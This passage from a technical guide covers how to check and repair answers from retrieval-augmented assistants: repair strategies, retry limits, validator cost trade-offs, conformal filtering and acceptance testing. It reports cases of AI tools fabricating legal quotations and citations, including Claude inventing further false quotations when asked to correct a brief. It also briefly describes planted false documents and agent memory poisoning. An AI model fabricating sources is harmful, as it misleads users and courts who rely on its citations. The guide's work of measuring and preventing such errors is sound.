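Deletion works well here because the rest of the answer is supported and useful. The remaining text still needs some rewording, since cutting "it's $75" from the second sentence leaves "In Japan, which the regional office sets." Deletion can also mislead the employee. If the policy covers dinner but not alcohol, and the validator wrongly rejects the sentence about alcohol, the employee sees only "You can claim dinner."

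A short notice helps with both problems. "I couldn't confirm a figure for Japan" is safer than "The policy has no figure for Japan", because the validator may have rejected a correct claim. After a failed check, the software still has a draft and can keep the parts that passed, unlike when it refuses before generation.

### Deleting, replacing and rewriting

*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) compared the first three responses to a failed check on RAGTruth, a benchmark of model-written text in which people have marked the unsupported parts. A detector trained on RAGTruth flagged 916 of 2,700 test outputs: 578 descriptions of structured data, 204 summaries and 134 answers to questions. Annotators had found unsupported content in 740 of these and none in the other 176.

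Software split these answers into 7,926 claims, and Qwen 2.5 32B estimated the probability that the source supported each one. The 3,014 claims that scored below 0.5 went to repair. The researchers then produced three versions of every answer:

1. Deletion removed all the low-scoring claims.
2. Replacement tried the source fragment that overlapped most with the claim. If the fragment failed a second check, the software deleted the claim.
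3. Rewriting had a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B, correct the claim. If the new wording failed the second check, the software tried replacement and then deletion.

The second check looked for numbers, dates and names that weren't in the source, then estimated support again. The smaller model proposed 1,686 rewrites, and 913 passed. The software replaced another 459 claims with source text and deleted 1,642, so even the version with rewriting deleted more than half of the flagged claims.

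Three models then judged the complete answers. The table gives percentages, some of them calculated from the published differences.

| | Original | Deletion | Replacement | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims kept | 100 | 62.0 | 71.6 | 79.3 |
| Text kept | 100 | 64.3 | 74.8 | 80.1 |
| Answers with unsupported content, judged by Qwen 2.5 32B | 93.6 | 54.4 | 61.9 | 65.2 |
| Same, judged by Llama 3.1 70B | 91.4 | 65.3 | 69.1 | 70.5 |
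| Same, judged by Gemma 2 27B | 99.2 | 95.0 | 96.4 | 97.7 |

Rewriting reduced the share of bad answers by 28.4 percentage points when Qwen was the judge, 20.9 when Llama was and 1.5 when Gemma was. Gemma's figure is weak evidence about rewriting because Gemma also flagged unsupported content in 97.7% of the answers that people had marked as clean, and a judge that rejects nearly everything can't register much improvement. Qwen's figure may be too high because the same model was also used to select which repairs to accept. Qwen and Llama also rejected about three quarters of the clean answers.

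All three judges ranked deletion first and rewriting last, although Llama's gap between replacement and rewriting could be due to chance. So the order is more credible than any of the percentages. But this measure favors deletion, because a shorter answer has fewer claims for a judge to reject. Mulakkayala and colleagues point out that a system can look arbitrarily good by deleting more of each answer. They didn't measure whether the repaired answers were complete, helpful or fluent.

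For the 134 answers to questions, which most resemble a travel assistant's answers, deletion lowered Qwen's rate from 87.3% to 38.8% and rewriting lowered it to 53.0%. About half of the claims in those answers were sent for repair, which would leave many employees with very little of an answer.

False alarms probably account for some of this loss. Where the researchers could match claims to the human annotations, the validator had a miss rate of 14% and a false alarm rate of 27%. Annotators hadn't marked most of the claims it flagged. As a result, the system edited 83.5% of the clean answers, and deletion removed about a quarter of their text. Some of those edits may have been right. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) reports that a second round of annotation found unsupported content in 676 RAGTruth answers that the first round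 had left unmarked. Nobody has checked how many of the 176 clean answers are among them.

#### When source text replaces the wrong claim

One flagged claim was "The ambiance is classy and casual, with upscale and trendy elements." The software replaced it with a sentence from the source about the menu being "too scattered and overwhelming". The replacement lost the original meaning, but every measure in the study counted it as content the repair had kept.

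The second check couldn't prevent this, because a source always supports its own sentences. The same thing could happen to "The meal limit for trips to Japan is $75 a day." S1 shares "meal", "trips" and "a day" with that claim, so a search for overlapping words might replace it with "Meals on domestic trips: up to $60 a day." The software therefore also has to test whether the replacement is about the same thing as the claim. If that test isn't reliable, displaying the whole passage in a separate box is safer than inserting a sentence into the answer.

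Rewriting worked better than deletion when a claim was partly right. In one example, a woman could receive 15 years in prison, according to the source, and the answer added that police had arrested her on March 26. Deletion removed both details, while rewriting kept the possible prison term and removed only the date.

A narrow prompt can limit the damage from rewriting. *Self-Correction Can Amplify Hallucinations* (2026), a paper on models that also handle images, uses a prompt that allows three actions for each flagged claim: correct it if it contradicts the input, keep it if the input supports it, and otherwise remove it. The prompt forbids new details and changes to other claims, except small ones that keep the text coherent. A model can break these rules, but ordinary code can compare the unflagged sentences before and after the repair and reject the repair if they changed.

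### Checking a draft before committing to it

A system can also make revision part of writing the answer. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PAVE*, describe a method with four steps:

1. The model extracts short facts from the passages that bear on the question.
2. It drafts an answer and a brief rationale from those facts.
3. A separate prompt scores how well the facts support the draft, from 0 to 1.
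4. If the score is below a fixed threshold, the model revises the draft.

For the Japan question, the facts might be "Domestic trips have a meal limit of $60 a day" and "The regional office sets limits for international trips." A draft that gives a limit of $75 should get a low score, and the revision could then refer the employee to the regional office.

The experiments used GPT-4o mini on 1,000 questions from each of two datasets. PubMedQA contains biomedical questions answered with yes, no or maybe, and SQuAD contains questions answered with short spans of the supplied text. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

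| | PubMedQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 71.2 | 62.4 |
| Extracted facts weighted by importance | 69.8 | 47.7 |
| Support scoring without extracted facts | 71.9 | 63.6 |
| PAVE | 73.3 | 95.1 |

The gain on PubMedQA could be chance, but the gain on SQuAD is far too large for that, and PAVE still scored 92.8% on a larger sample of 5,000 questions. Some of the SQuAD gain may come from shorter answers, though. On 100 questions, PAVE corrected 23 of the 25 errors that support scoring alone had left and introduced one new error, while the median answer shrank from 71 tokens to 2. The grading was meant to accept longer answers with the same meaning, but a two-token answer is much easier to mark as correct. The only other version with extracted facts also weighted them by importance, and it did worse than ordinary RAG on both datasets. No version used unweighted facts without scoring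 and revision, so the experiment can't show how much the revision step contributed.

PAVE has two weaknesses. First, its scoring step compares the draft with the extracted facts, not with the passages themselves. If the extraction shortens S1 to "Meals: up to $60 a day", the answer "$60" for Japan will get a high score. Second, PAVE releases a revised answer without scoring it again. It makes three model calls for every question and a fourth when it revises, so scoring the revision would add a fifth call for those questions only.

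### Why repaired text needs the same checks

Paul Wilkins, a Louisiana lawyer, skipped that last check in a personal injury case against Lowe's. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff* (2026) reproduces the court's account. Wilkins had Anthropic's Claude draft a brief, and a law clerk found invented quotations in it. Wilkins showed Claude the errors, asked it to correct them, and filed the new version without reading it.

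The new version also had seven false quotations, which are listed in the judge's order of April 7, *Herbert Brooks v. Lowes Home Centers LLC* (Edwards, 2026). Two were nearly right. One had "policy" where the earlier court had written "purpose", and the other had "tortfeasor" instead of "defendant". A person skimming the brief could easily have missed both, but an exact text search of the cited opinions would have rejected all seven.

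On May 18 the judge fined Wilkins $1,000. He also ordered him to take a three-hour course on using AI in legal practice, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). Wilkins has promised that "a human with a law degree" will check every citation and quotation before filing.

The clerk's review had worked, but it covered only the first draft. The list of false quotations didn't supply the real ones, so if Claude didn't have the opinions' text when it made the corrections, it could only produce more wording that sounded like a court's. A repair step should therefore receive the source text along with the list of errors, and its output should go through every check that the original answer did.

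Automatic repair has the same problem on a larger scale. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes a system that keeps correcting an answer until the answer passes its validator, which took 1.3 rounds on average. An audit confirmed 284 hallucinations in the first drafts, and only 26 of them remained unresolved. This is good evidence that repair can work, but the corrections also introduced 17 new errors that reached the final answers.

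Some errors and vague answers arose because the validator rejected acceptable claims. Among 160 cases that the researchers classified, the validator rejected 15 correct claims, which the system then rewrote into errors. Another 11 claims were medically defensible but had no support in the guidelines, and the system typically weakened them until they passed. In a travel assistant, "$75 a day" could become "Limits in Japan may vary", which is harmless but useless to the employee.

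### The danger of retrying until an answer passes

Many builders would respond to a failed check by generating the answer again. This is easy to program and often works when the first failure was a fluke. But the validator occasionally misses errors, so without a limit on retries, some answer will almost certainly pass eventually, even if every attempt is ungrounded.

Let p be the chance that a draft is unsupported, m the validator's miss rate and f its false alarm rate. An unsupported draft occurs and passes with probability pm, and a supported draft occurs and passes with probability (1 − p)(1 − f). If the drafts are independent, the unsupported share of released answers is

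pm / (pm + (1 − p)(1 − f))

For a question that the sources barely cover, p might be 0.9, with m = 0.25 and f = 0.10. Out of 1,000 first drafts, the validator releases 225 unsupported answers and 90 supported ones, and blocks the other 685. With one attempt, an employee gets an unsupported answer 22.5% of the time. If the software retries until a draft passes, every employee gets an answer, but 225/315 = 71.4% of those answers are unsupported.

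Each result for N attempts is the corresponding share of released answers multiplied by 1 − 0.685^N, the chance that at least one draft passes.

| Attempts allowed | Unsupported answer | Supported answer | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.5% | 9.0% | 68.5% |
| 2 | 37.9% | 15.2% | 46.9% |
| 3 | 48.5% | 19.4% | 32.1% |
| 5 | 60.7% | 24.3% | 15.1% |
| Unlimited | 71.4% | 28.6% | 0% |

Retrying makes the system release more answers to a question like this, and 71.4% of them are unsupported whatever the retry limit. The validator protects the employee mostly by leaving such a question unanswered, and retrying removes that protection.

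Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this problem in programming, where software keeps generating code until a version passes a set of tests. When they accounted for the harm from faulty code, the best number of attempts was often five or fewer, even if attempts were free, and could be zero when the model was weak and errors were serious.

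#### Finding a limit

A builder can't set p for each question, because the software has no measure of how well the sources cover it. But a rejection is evidence that they cover it badly. Suppose 100 of 1,000 questions are like the one above, and for the other 900 the model writes an unsupported draft only 2% of the time. The validator has the same error rates for all 1,000. The table shows the net score, which again subtracts three points for each unsupported answer and is calculated from unrounded figures.

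| Attempt | Questions that reach it | Supported answers released | Unsupported answers released | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 803 | 27 | +722 |
| Second | 170 | 96 | 16 | +48 |
| Third | 58 | 14 | 11 | −17 |
| Fourth | 33 | 4 | 7 | −18 |

The second attempt is worth making because the sources cover 102 of the 170 questions that reach it, and the check wrongly rejected most of the first drafts for those 102. The sources barely cover 47 of the 58 questions that reach the third attempt, and retrying at that point does more harm than good. If the penalty for an unsupported answer were ten points, even the second attempt would lower the score.

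Real drafts aren't independent, so a second attempt will probably recover fewer good answers than the table suggests. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives the same ceiling for repeated attempts and measures how far real ones depart from independence. Llama 3 8B solved math problems 27% of the time on average. Ten independent attempts at equally hard problems would include a correct answer 96% of the time, but the real figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved some of the problems. Similarly, if a travel assistant's passages lack the Tokyo limit, a second draft from the same passages can't supply it.

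Validators repeat their mistakes too. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to one set of math problems were accepted by at least six of eight judges. Taking a majority of nine judgments instead of one raised the acceptance of wrong answers on that set from 50.7% to 53.4%, although it helped on a set of science questions. If a validator wrongly rejects "$60 a day" because of how S1 is worded, it may reject the next draft for the same reason.

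### A retry limit and a fallback

One retry is a sensible limit for most assistants, and the legal system CiteGuard-RAG also regenerates an answer only once. The retry should change something. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes repeating an attempt from adding a new source. If a second search finds the Tokyo memo and p falls from 0.9 to 0.05, then by the formula, the unsupported share of released answers falls from 71.4% to 1.4%.

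After a failed check, the software could apply these rules in order:

1. If a quotation is inexact, insert the stored text of the passage it came from. This doesn't need a model.
2. If a claim fails and the rest of the answer makes sense without it, delete the claim and add a fixed notice that the system couldn't confirm that point.
3. If the failed claim was the main point of the question, search again with different words and generate one new answer.
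4. Run every check on the result, including the parts that passed before if their wording has changed.
5. If it fails again, show the most relevant passages with a fixed sentence and no generated prose. If no passage is relevant, abstain.
6. Send the question to a person if a mistake would be expensive or if the employee asks for one.

The last rule has to be selective. In the example above, 58 of 1,000 questions remain after two attempts. At 10,000 questions a day, that would be about 580, or almost 50 hours of review at five minutes each. The reviewer should see the question and passages before the rejected draft, since a plausible answer such as "$75" could influence the decision.

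The software should also enforce the limit itself and count attempts across the whole question. If the search, the citation check and the validator can each trigger three retries, the system could generate dozens of drafts without breaking any single limit. A time limit is useful for the same reason. When it runs out, the software should go straight to the fifth rule and never release the latest draft unchecked.

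The $75 claim was the main point for the employee who asked only about Japan, so the software searches again for "per diem Japan". If it finds the Tokyo memo, the new answer can give the real limit. If it doesn't, and the second draft also fails, the employee sees "I couldn't confirm a figure for Japan" followed by the text of S2, and knows to ask the regional office.

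## Judging whether the whole system works

Suppose the travel assistant drafts 10,000 answers, and 8% of them contain an unsupported claim. Its validator has a miss rate of 25% and a false alarm rate of 10%.

| | Drafted | Stopped | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported answers | 800 | 600 | 200 |
| Supported answers | 9,200 | 920 | 8,280 |
| All answers | 10,000 | 1,520 | 8,480 |

The validator reduces the unsupported share from 8% of all answers to 2.4% of the answers that get through (200 of 8,480). But it also blocks 920 supported answers to catch 600 unsupported ones, because supported answers are so common that even a low false alarm rate affects many of them.

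### When a validator is worth having

As before, p is the unsupported share of drafts, m the miss rate and f the false alarm rate. Let B be the cost of a bad answer that reaches the user, and W the cost of wrongly stopping a good one. For each draft, the validator saves p(1 − m)B on average and loses (1 − p)fW, so it is worth having if

p(1 − m) × B > (1 − p)f × W

It therefore breaks even when

B/W = (1 − p)f / (p(1 − m))

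At p = 8%, this ratio is (0.92 × 0.10) / (0.08 × 0.75) = 1.5, so the validator helps if a bad answer does more than 1.5 times as much harm as wrongly stopping a good one. The table shows what happens as the underlying model improves and the validator stays the same.

| Unsupported drafts | Bad answers stopped, per 10,000 | Good answers stopped, per 10,000 | Break-even cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
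| 8% | 600 | 920 | 1.5 |
| 4% | 300 | 960 | 3.2 |
| 2% | 150 | 980 | 6.5 |
| 1% | 75 | 990 | 13 |

Each time the model's error rate halves, the required ratio roughly doubles. A better model's remaining errors may also be harder to detect. If the miss rate rose to 50% at p = 1%, the ratio would be about 20.

So the case for a validator gets weaker as models improve, unless errors are very harmful. An employee who relies on a wrong meal limit might lose $15, but a lawyer who files an invented quotation can face a fine and damage a client's case. If a bad answer does several hundred times as much harm as a wrongly stopped one, this validator is worth having even at p = 0.1%, where the break-even ratio is 133.

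W also depends on what the user sees when the validator blocks an answer. If the software displays S1 instead, the employee can still find the $60 limit, so a false alarm does little harm. It does more harm if the software only refuses to answer.

Lowering the false alarm rate is often the best way to improve a validator for a strong model. If 1% of the model's answers are bad, catching all of them would reduce the number of false alarms per bad answer caught only from 13 to 10, while cutting the false alarm rate from 10% to 2% would reduce it to 2.6.

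p can differ greatly between questions, which the average doesn't show. The assistant in the earlier example had an unsupported rate of 4.3% overall but 25% on unanswerable questions. With a cost ratio of 3, the validator would barely break even overall, but on unanswerable questions it would break even at a ratio of only 0.4. A builder can therefore run the validator only on riskier answers, such as those whose passages got a low sufficiency score.

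### Why layers may share their mistakes

Adding a second validator with the same 25% miss rate seems to reduce the combined miss rate to 25% × 25% = 6.25%, leaving 50 bad answers out of 800. This holds only if the two validators make their errors independently. In general,

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

On Seo and colleagues' examples, Claude was also wrong in almost half of the cases where o1 was wrong. If the second validator misses half of the 200 bad answers that the first one missed, 100 remain, but all 200 remain if it misses exactly the same answers as the first.

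The task is harder for a second validator than for the first, even if the two are independent, because only 2.4% of the answers that reach the second are bad. It catches 150 of these and stops another 828 good answers, so its break-even ratio is 5.5.

Some layers can't catch certain errors. The lookups that confirm a source exists and was retrieved will always miss the error in "$75 a day [S2]", so including their 100% miss rate in the multiplication doesn't change the result.

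Several layers can also fail for the same reason. If bad chunking separates "up to $60 a day" from the words "domestic trips", the sufficiency gate, the model and the validator all read the same damaged text, and all three may accept $60 as the limit for Japan. Five layers that each miss 10% of errors independently would let through one error in 100,000, but a single damaged chunk could make all five fail.

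The builder can measure how much the layers' misses overlap by running every layer on the same set of bad answers, including those an earlier layer would have stopped, and counting how many answers get past every layer.

### What a statistical guarantee covers

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) offers a stronger assurance than a measured error rate. It shows how to set a threshold for deleting claims so that everything left in an answer is correct with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The method works with any model and any way of scoring claims.

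The builder first collects n calibration questions with answers from the system, scores every claim, and has people label the claims. One answer might look like this:

| Claim | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic trips have a limit of $60 a day. | 0.95 | Supported |
| The limit for Japan is $75. | 0.70 | Unsupported |
| The regional office sets the limit for Japan. | 0.60 | Supported |

To remove the unsupported claim, the threshold has to be just above 0.70, which also removes the third claim. Software finds the lowest safe threshold for each calibration answer in this way, sorts the n thresholds from lowest to highest, and picks the one in position

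k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

where α is the permitted failure rate. With 99 questions and α = 10%, k is 90. The assistant then deletes every claim that scores below the 90th threshold.

If the new question comes from the same source as the other 99, its lowest safe threshold is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th calibration threshold. When that happens, every claim that survives is supported.

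The argument requires exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration questions and the new one wouldn't change their joint probabilities. Random draws from the same stream of questions satisfy this, but questions that developers wrote before launch probably don't. The labels also have to be right, because the guarantee covers only what the labeller counts as supported.

The guarantee is an average over all questions, so a 90% success rate could combine 99% on domestic trips with 50% on trips to Japan. An empty answer also counts as a success, because it contains no unsupported claims.

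Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 without documents. For short biographies, it raised the share of answers with no false claims from 30% to 80% while keeping most of the claims. Results with retrieved documents have been less encouraging. In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) used up to three rounds of search per question, with each search building on the last. They tested two small models on 60 questions from each of three datasets. Without filtering, 56 to 76% of answers were fully supported. Filtering with a 95% target raised this to 96 to 97%, but left only 10 to 51% of answers with any content.

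The table shows two of the datasets for GPT-4o mini, in percent.

| Target | Natural Questions: answers with content | Of those, fully supported | TriviaQA: answers with content | Of those, fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 64.6 | 70.3 | 92.6 | 80.7 |
| 90 | 32.0 | 73.9 | 78.0 | 89.5 |
| 95 | 9.7 | 71.7 | 48.4 | 95.1 |

On TriviaQA, a stricter target gave fewer but more reliable answers. On Natural Questions, it removed most of the answers, and the rest were hardly more reliable. At the 95% target, more than one in four of the answers users received still contained an unsupported claim.

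The scoring formula probably explains part of this. It multiplies a passage's similarity to the question by its similarity to the claim, and S2 would resemble both the question and an invented meal limit for Japan. The guarantee holds even when the formula scores claims poorly, but the system then meets it by deleting nearly everything.

Each threshold also depends on only 30 calibration questions. For the 95% target, k is 31 × 0.95 rounded up, or 30, so the calibration answer that needed the strictest filter set the threshold for every other answer. GPT-4o mini also labelled its own claims, and people might have judged some of them differently.

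Chen, Chen and colleagues (*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, 2026) tested what happens when exchangeability fails. They calibrated the filter on claims written by GPT-4, then used it on answers from the much smaller Qwen3-4B. The share of fully factual answers fell below the target for some scoring methods, especially on math problems. It also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding similar false claims to the calibration set restored the target rate but left many more answers empty.

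A conformal filter can also select passages before the model writes. Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction* that this improved answer quality by up to 6% on some datasets. They warn that the guarantee doesn't always hold, because it requires exchangeability, which depends on how the builder sets up the search.

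### Comparisons with and without enforcement

The most direct way to judge enforcement is to run the same system with and without it. Barua and colleagues did this with CiteGuard-RAG, their retrieval-augmented system for law, and the difference looks very large.

| | With validation | Without validation |
|---|---|---|
| Search finds the right evidence | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| Correct, grounded answers | 98.3% | 8.7% |
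| Valid citations | 98.3% | 12.3% |
| Hallucinations | 0.0% | 18.6% |

Validation alone can't explain this result. The system generates a new answer whenever the validator rejects one, which happened for only 0.9% of questions. Nearly all the first drafts must therefore have passed, and releasing them unchecked couldn't reduce the share of correct answers by 90 percentage points. Something else must have changed between the two versions, perhaps the instruction to cite sources.

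The 0% hallucination rate is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the same validator filters the answers and counts the hallucinations. If a system releases only the answers its validator accepts, the measured rate will be close to zero no matter how lenient the validator is.

This one is very lenient. A sentence with a valid citation passes if at least 10% of its words occur in the cited passage, or if its embedding similarity to the passage is at least 0.40. "The daily meal limit for trips to Japan is $75 [S2]" has ten different words, counting "$75". Three of them ("the", "for" and "trips") are also in S2, so the overlap is 30% and the sentence passes. If the software ignores common words such as "the" and "for", the overlap is one word in six, and the sentence still passes.

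The researchers also tested the system on questions about privacy policies (PrivacyQA) and on finding clauses in contracts (CUAD).

| | Housing law | PrivacyQA | CUAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 150 | 200 | 50 |
| Valid citations | 98.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Correct answers | 98.3% | 68.5% | 54.0% |
| Answerable questions refused | 1.8% | 18.7% | 56.0% |
| Unanswerable questions answered | 3.6% | 23.5% | 8.0% |
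| Unsupported claims, by the system's own criteria | 0% | 0% | 6.0% |

Citations remained valid outside housing law because software can enforce valid identifiers on any subject, but accuracy fell and refusals rose. Some of the drop in accuracy may reflect differences in the task, since CUAD asks for exact clauses and PrivacyQA's reference answers are long passages.

On PrivacyQA, the system answered almost a quarter of the questions it should have refused, yet its validator found no unsupported claims. Some of those answers may have stated true but irrelevant facts. Others were probably on topic but lacked real support, an error that similarity-based tests tend to miss.

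*Reliability by design* (2026) tests twelve models on 75 legal tasks without retrieval, with basic RAG, and with a pipeline that adds several optimisations, giving 2,700 answers in total. It measures false citations and fabricated facts separately. Comparing basic RAG with the full pipeline can't show how much any one optimisation contributes.

The number of answers can also make the results look more precise than they are. Each condition has 900 answers, but all twelve models worked on the same tasks, so the answers may not be independent. If they were independent, 900 answers without an error would rule out failure rates above about 0.3%. If the tasks determine most of the errors, the effective sample is closer to 75, and finding no errors would rule out only rates above about 4%.

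### Commercial legal research tools

Legal publishers were among the first companies to sell RAG systems with strong claims about grounding, and some advertised "hallucination-free" citations. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested the publishers' products on more than 200 legal questions and reviewed the answers by hand. They registered the study design before collecting results, which made it harder to choose favourable measures afterwards. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained false information or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement.

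Lexis+ AI answered 65% of questions accurately and hallucinated on 17%. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research answered 42% accurately and hallucinated on 33%. According to LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024), Westlaw's tool hallucinated more partly because its answers were longer. A third tool, Ask Practical Law AI, gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of questions. All three hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without a legal database, but they fell far short of their advertising.

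The study is now mainly of historical interest. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* points out that it covers neither Lexis' Protégé, released in January 2025, nor Westlaw's CoCounsel, released that August. Newer products still make mistakes. beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) describes *U.S. v. Farris*, in which a federal appeals court found errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared with CoCounsel, though a single case doesn't show how often this happens.

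Vals' *VLAIR* (2025), a later test, compared three specialised legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) with ChatGPT and a group of lawyers on about 200 questions, using answers collected in July 2025. At least two lawyers or law librarians scored each answer without knowing who had produced it. Accuracy was 78 to 81% for the legal products and 80% for ChatGPT, which could search the web. The legal products scored an average of 6 points higher than ChatGPT on the quality of their sources. So specialised databases seem to have improved the citations without making the answers more accurate.

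These results can't show whether the tools in the Stanford study have improved, because Vals tested different products and didn't report a hallucination rate. The sample is also selective, since vendors could withdraw before publication. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) says that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private.

A builder should also check which answers earn credit on such a test. When ChatGPT couldn't find a judgment or law, it often said so and answered from memory, and sometimes earned partial credit. An answer from memory may be useful to a lawyer who plans to verify it, but a test of a system meant to use only its documents should count it as a failure.

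### What grounded answers can leave out

Even a perfect validator can't detect a false source, including one somebody planted. If anyone in the company can add files to the index, an employee could upload a memo that lists the meal limit in Japan as $900 a day. The assistant would cite it accurately, and every check would pass. The builder has to prevent this earlier, by limiting who can add documents, recording who approved them, and removing old versions from the search.

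A validator also can't catch omissions, because it checks only what an answer says. "Domestic meals: up to $60 a day" is fully grounded, but if the policy also requires receipts within 30 days, the employee could miss the deadline and not be reimbursed. To measure omissions, a person has to list the facts each test answer needs and count how many the answer includes.

Selecting the wrong evidence can be even more misleading. LLRX describes an answer in which Lexis+ AI presented a rule from a case called *Arturo D.* as current law. The decision it cited was real and relevant, but had overruled that rule. A validator that saw only the decision's summary of the old rule might accept the answer.

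These problems are harder to detect when the assistant is an agent, a system in which the model decides what to do over several steps. *SoK*, a survey of RAG agents (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026), describes a working memory that holds both retrieved passages and the model's own intermediate conclusions. The final answer draws on everything in this memory, so an early guess can later serve as evidence.

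Suppose an employee asks about Osaka, and the agent wrongly concludes that Osaka belongs to the Seoul office. It then finds a genuine memo setting Seoul's limit at $70 and answers, "The limit for Osaka is $70." A validator that reads the whole working memory will find support for every part of this claim, because the memory includes the agent's mistaken conclusion. The builder can avoid this by storing the model's conclusions separately and checking answers only against the original documents. The answer would then also need a document that links Osaka to Seoul.

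Small error rates add up over many steps. If each step has an independent 2% chance of adding an unsupported conclusion, a ten-step task has about an 18% chance (1 − 0.98^10) of containing at least one. If the agent saves its conclusions for later tasks, one error can also affect other users. Mishra and colleagues list this kind of memory poisoning among the main risks of such systems.

### Where the model's own judgment helps

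The underlying model can deal with some of these problems because it reads the question and all the passages before it writes. It can report both limits when two policies differ, flag a $900 meal allowance as doubtful, mention the receipt deadline, or ask which country the employee is visiting. A validator can only accept or reject claims in a finished draft, so it can't add a missing warning.

One test question in the Vals evaluation named the wrong jurisdiction by mistake, and nobody running it noticed until the end. The lawyers and three of the four AI products recognised the mistake and answered under the correct law. A grader who compared those answers strictly with the question's instructions might have rejected them.

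One question is weak evidence, and Magesh and colleagues give a counterexample. When a user wrongly assumed that Justice Ginsburg had dissented from the Supreme Court decision legalising same-sex marriage, Ask Practical Law AI accepted the premise and added more false information.

A validator may reject a comment such as "These two memos disagree, and I can't tell which one is current" because it has no single passage to cite. Builders can still allow such judgments by giving them a separate field, labeled as the assistant's own observations. That field needs its own check for new names, figures and rules, or the model could put an unsupported claim such as "$75 a day" there.

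A builder could also use a second model to look for omissions and conflicts. This is a good idea for high-stakes questions, but the second model relies on the same kind of judgment as the first, and something may still be missing even if it finds no problems.

### An acceptance test

Before launch, the builder should test the complete system on questions that nobody used to write the prompt, choose a threshold or tune the validator. One way to run the test is as follows:

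1. Write down the acceptable rates of unsupported answers and wrongly withheld answers before seeing any results.
2. Run the system with the validator recording its verdicts but not acting on them, and save every draft with its passages.
3. Have people label the drafts without seeing the verdicts. Calculate p, m and f, and use the break-even formula to decide whether the validator is worth having.
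4. Turn enforcement on and run the same questions again. Label what users would see, including repaired answers and refusals.
5. Check whether each released answer is true, current and complete, as well as grounded.

People have to label both stopped and released drafts, because reviewing only the stopped ones can reveal false alarms but not misses, the bad answers that were released. In the 10,000-answer example, a random sample of 400 stopped drafts would contain about 158 bad ones, and a sample of 400 released drafts would contain about 9. Scaling these counts up to all the drafts gives an estimated miss rate of 24%, close to the true 25%. But if the released sample happened to contain 5 bad answers, the estimate would be 15%, and with 14 it would be 33%. The builder should therefore spend more of the labelling effort on released drafts.

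#### When the provider changes the model

The provider can change the underlying model even if the builder's code stays the same. Some providers let builders request a fixed version, such as the July 18, 2024 version of GPT-4o mini that Rehman and Yeh used. A fixed version delays the change until the builder wants a newer model or the provider retires the old one.

Switching to a better model can make the whole system worse. Suppose a new model reduces unsupported drafts from 8% to 4%, but its different wording raises the validator's false alarm rate from 10% to 20%. The net score subtracts three points for each unsupported answer released.

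| Per 10,000 drafts | Supported answers released | Unsupported answers released | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model with validator | 8,280 | 200 | 7,680 |
| New model with validator | 7,680 | 100 | 7,380 |
| New model without validator | 9,600 | 400 | 8,400 |

The new model does best without the validator, at least until the builder adjusts the threshold. A builder would miss this by testing only the model or by measuring only the share of unsupported answers. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that a conformal threshold also needs new calibration data after such a change.

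The builder should therefore rerun the whole test whenever the model, prompt, search settings or validator changes. Reusing the same questions makes it easier to see which answers got worse, but the builder should also add new ones each time, because repeated adjustments will fit the system to the old set. After a large change to the documents, the builder should update the reference answers and test again.

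#### Proof that the checks run

A good validator is useless if the software never calls it. *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Los Angeles insurance case in which State Farm's lawyers cited seven nonexistent cases across eight filings. One of the lawyers, who had used the legal AI platform Irys, said she had mistakenly believed it was connected to her firm's Westlaw subscription and checked citations internally. Irys' current documentation describes citation checking as a separate function.

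A builder can make the same mistake about a setting, a cloud service or a colleague's code. The simplest safeguard is to send known bad answers through the live system every day. The test set could include "$75 a day [S9]", "$75 a day [S2]" and an altered quotation from S1, along with good answers that should pass. The builder has to insert these answers after the generation step, because the model might not reproduce the errors.

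For each answer in production, the software should record which checks ran, their versions, and their results. It should withhold any answer without a complete record. It should also withhold the answer when a validator times out or returns an error, since some software treats a missing verdict as approval. The builder can test this by switching the validator off and confirming that the assistant falls back to showing passages.

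The daily totals can reveal faults too. A validator that normally blocks about 1,500 of 10,000 drafts and suddenly blocks none has probably stopped running.
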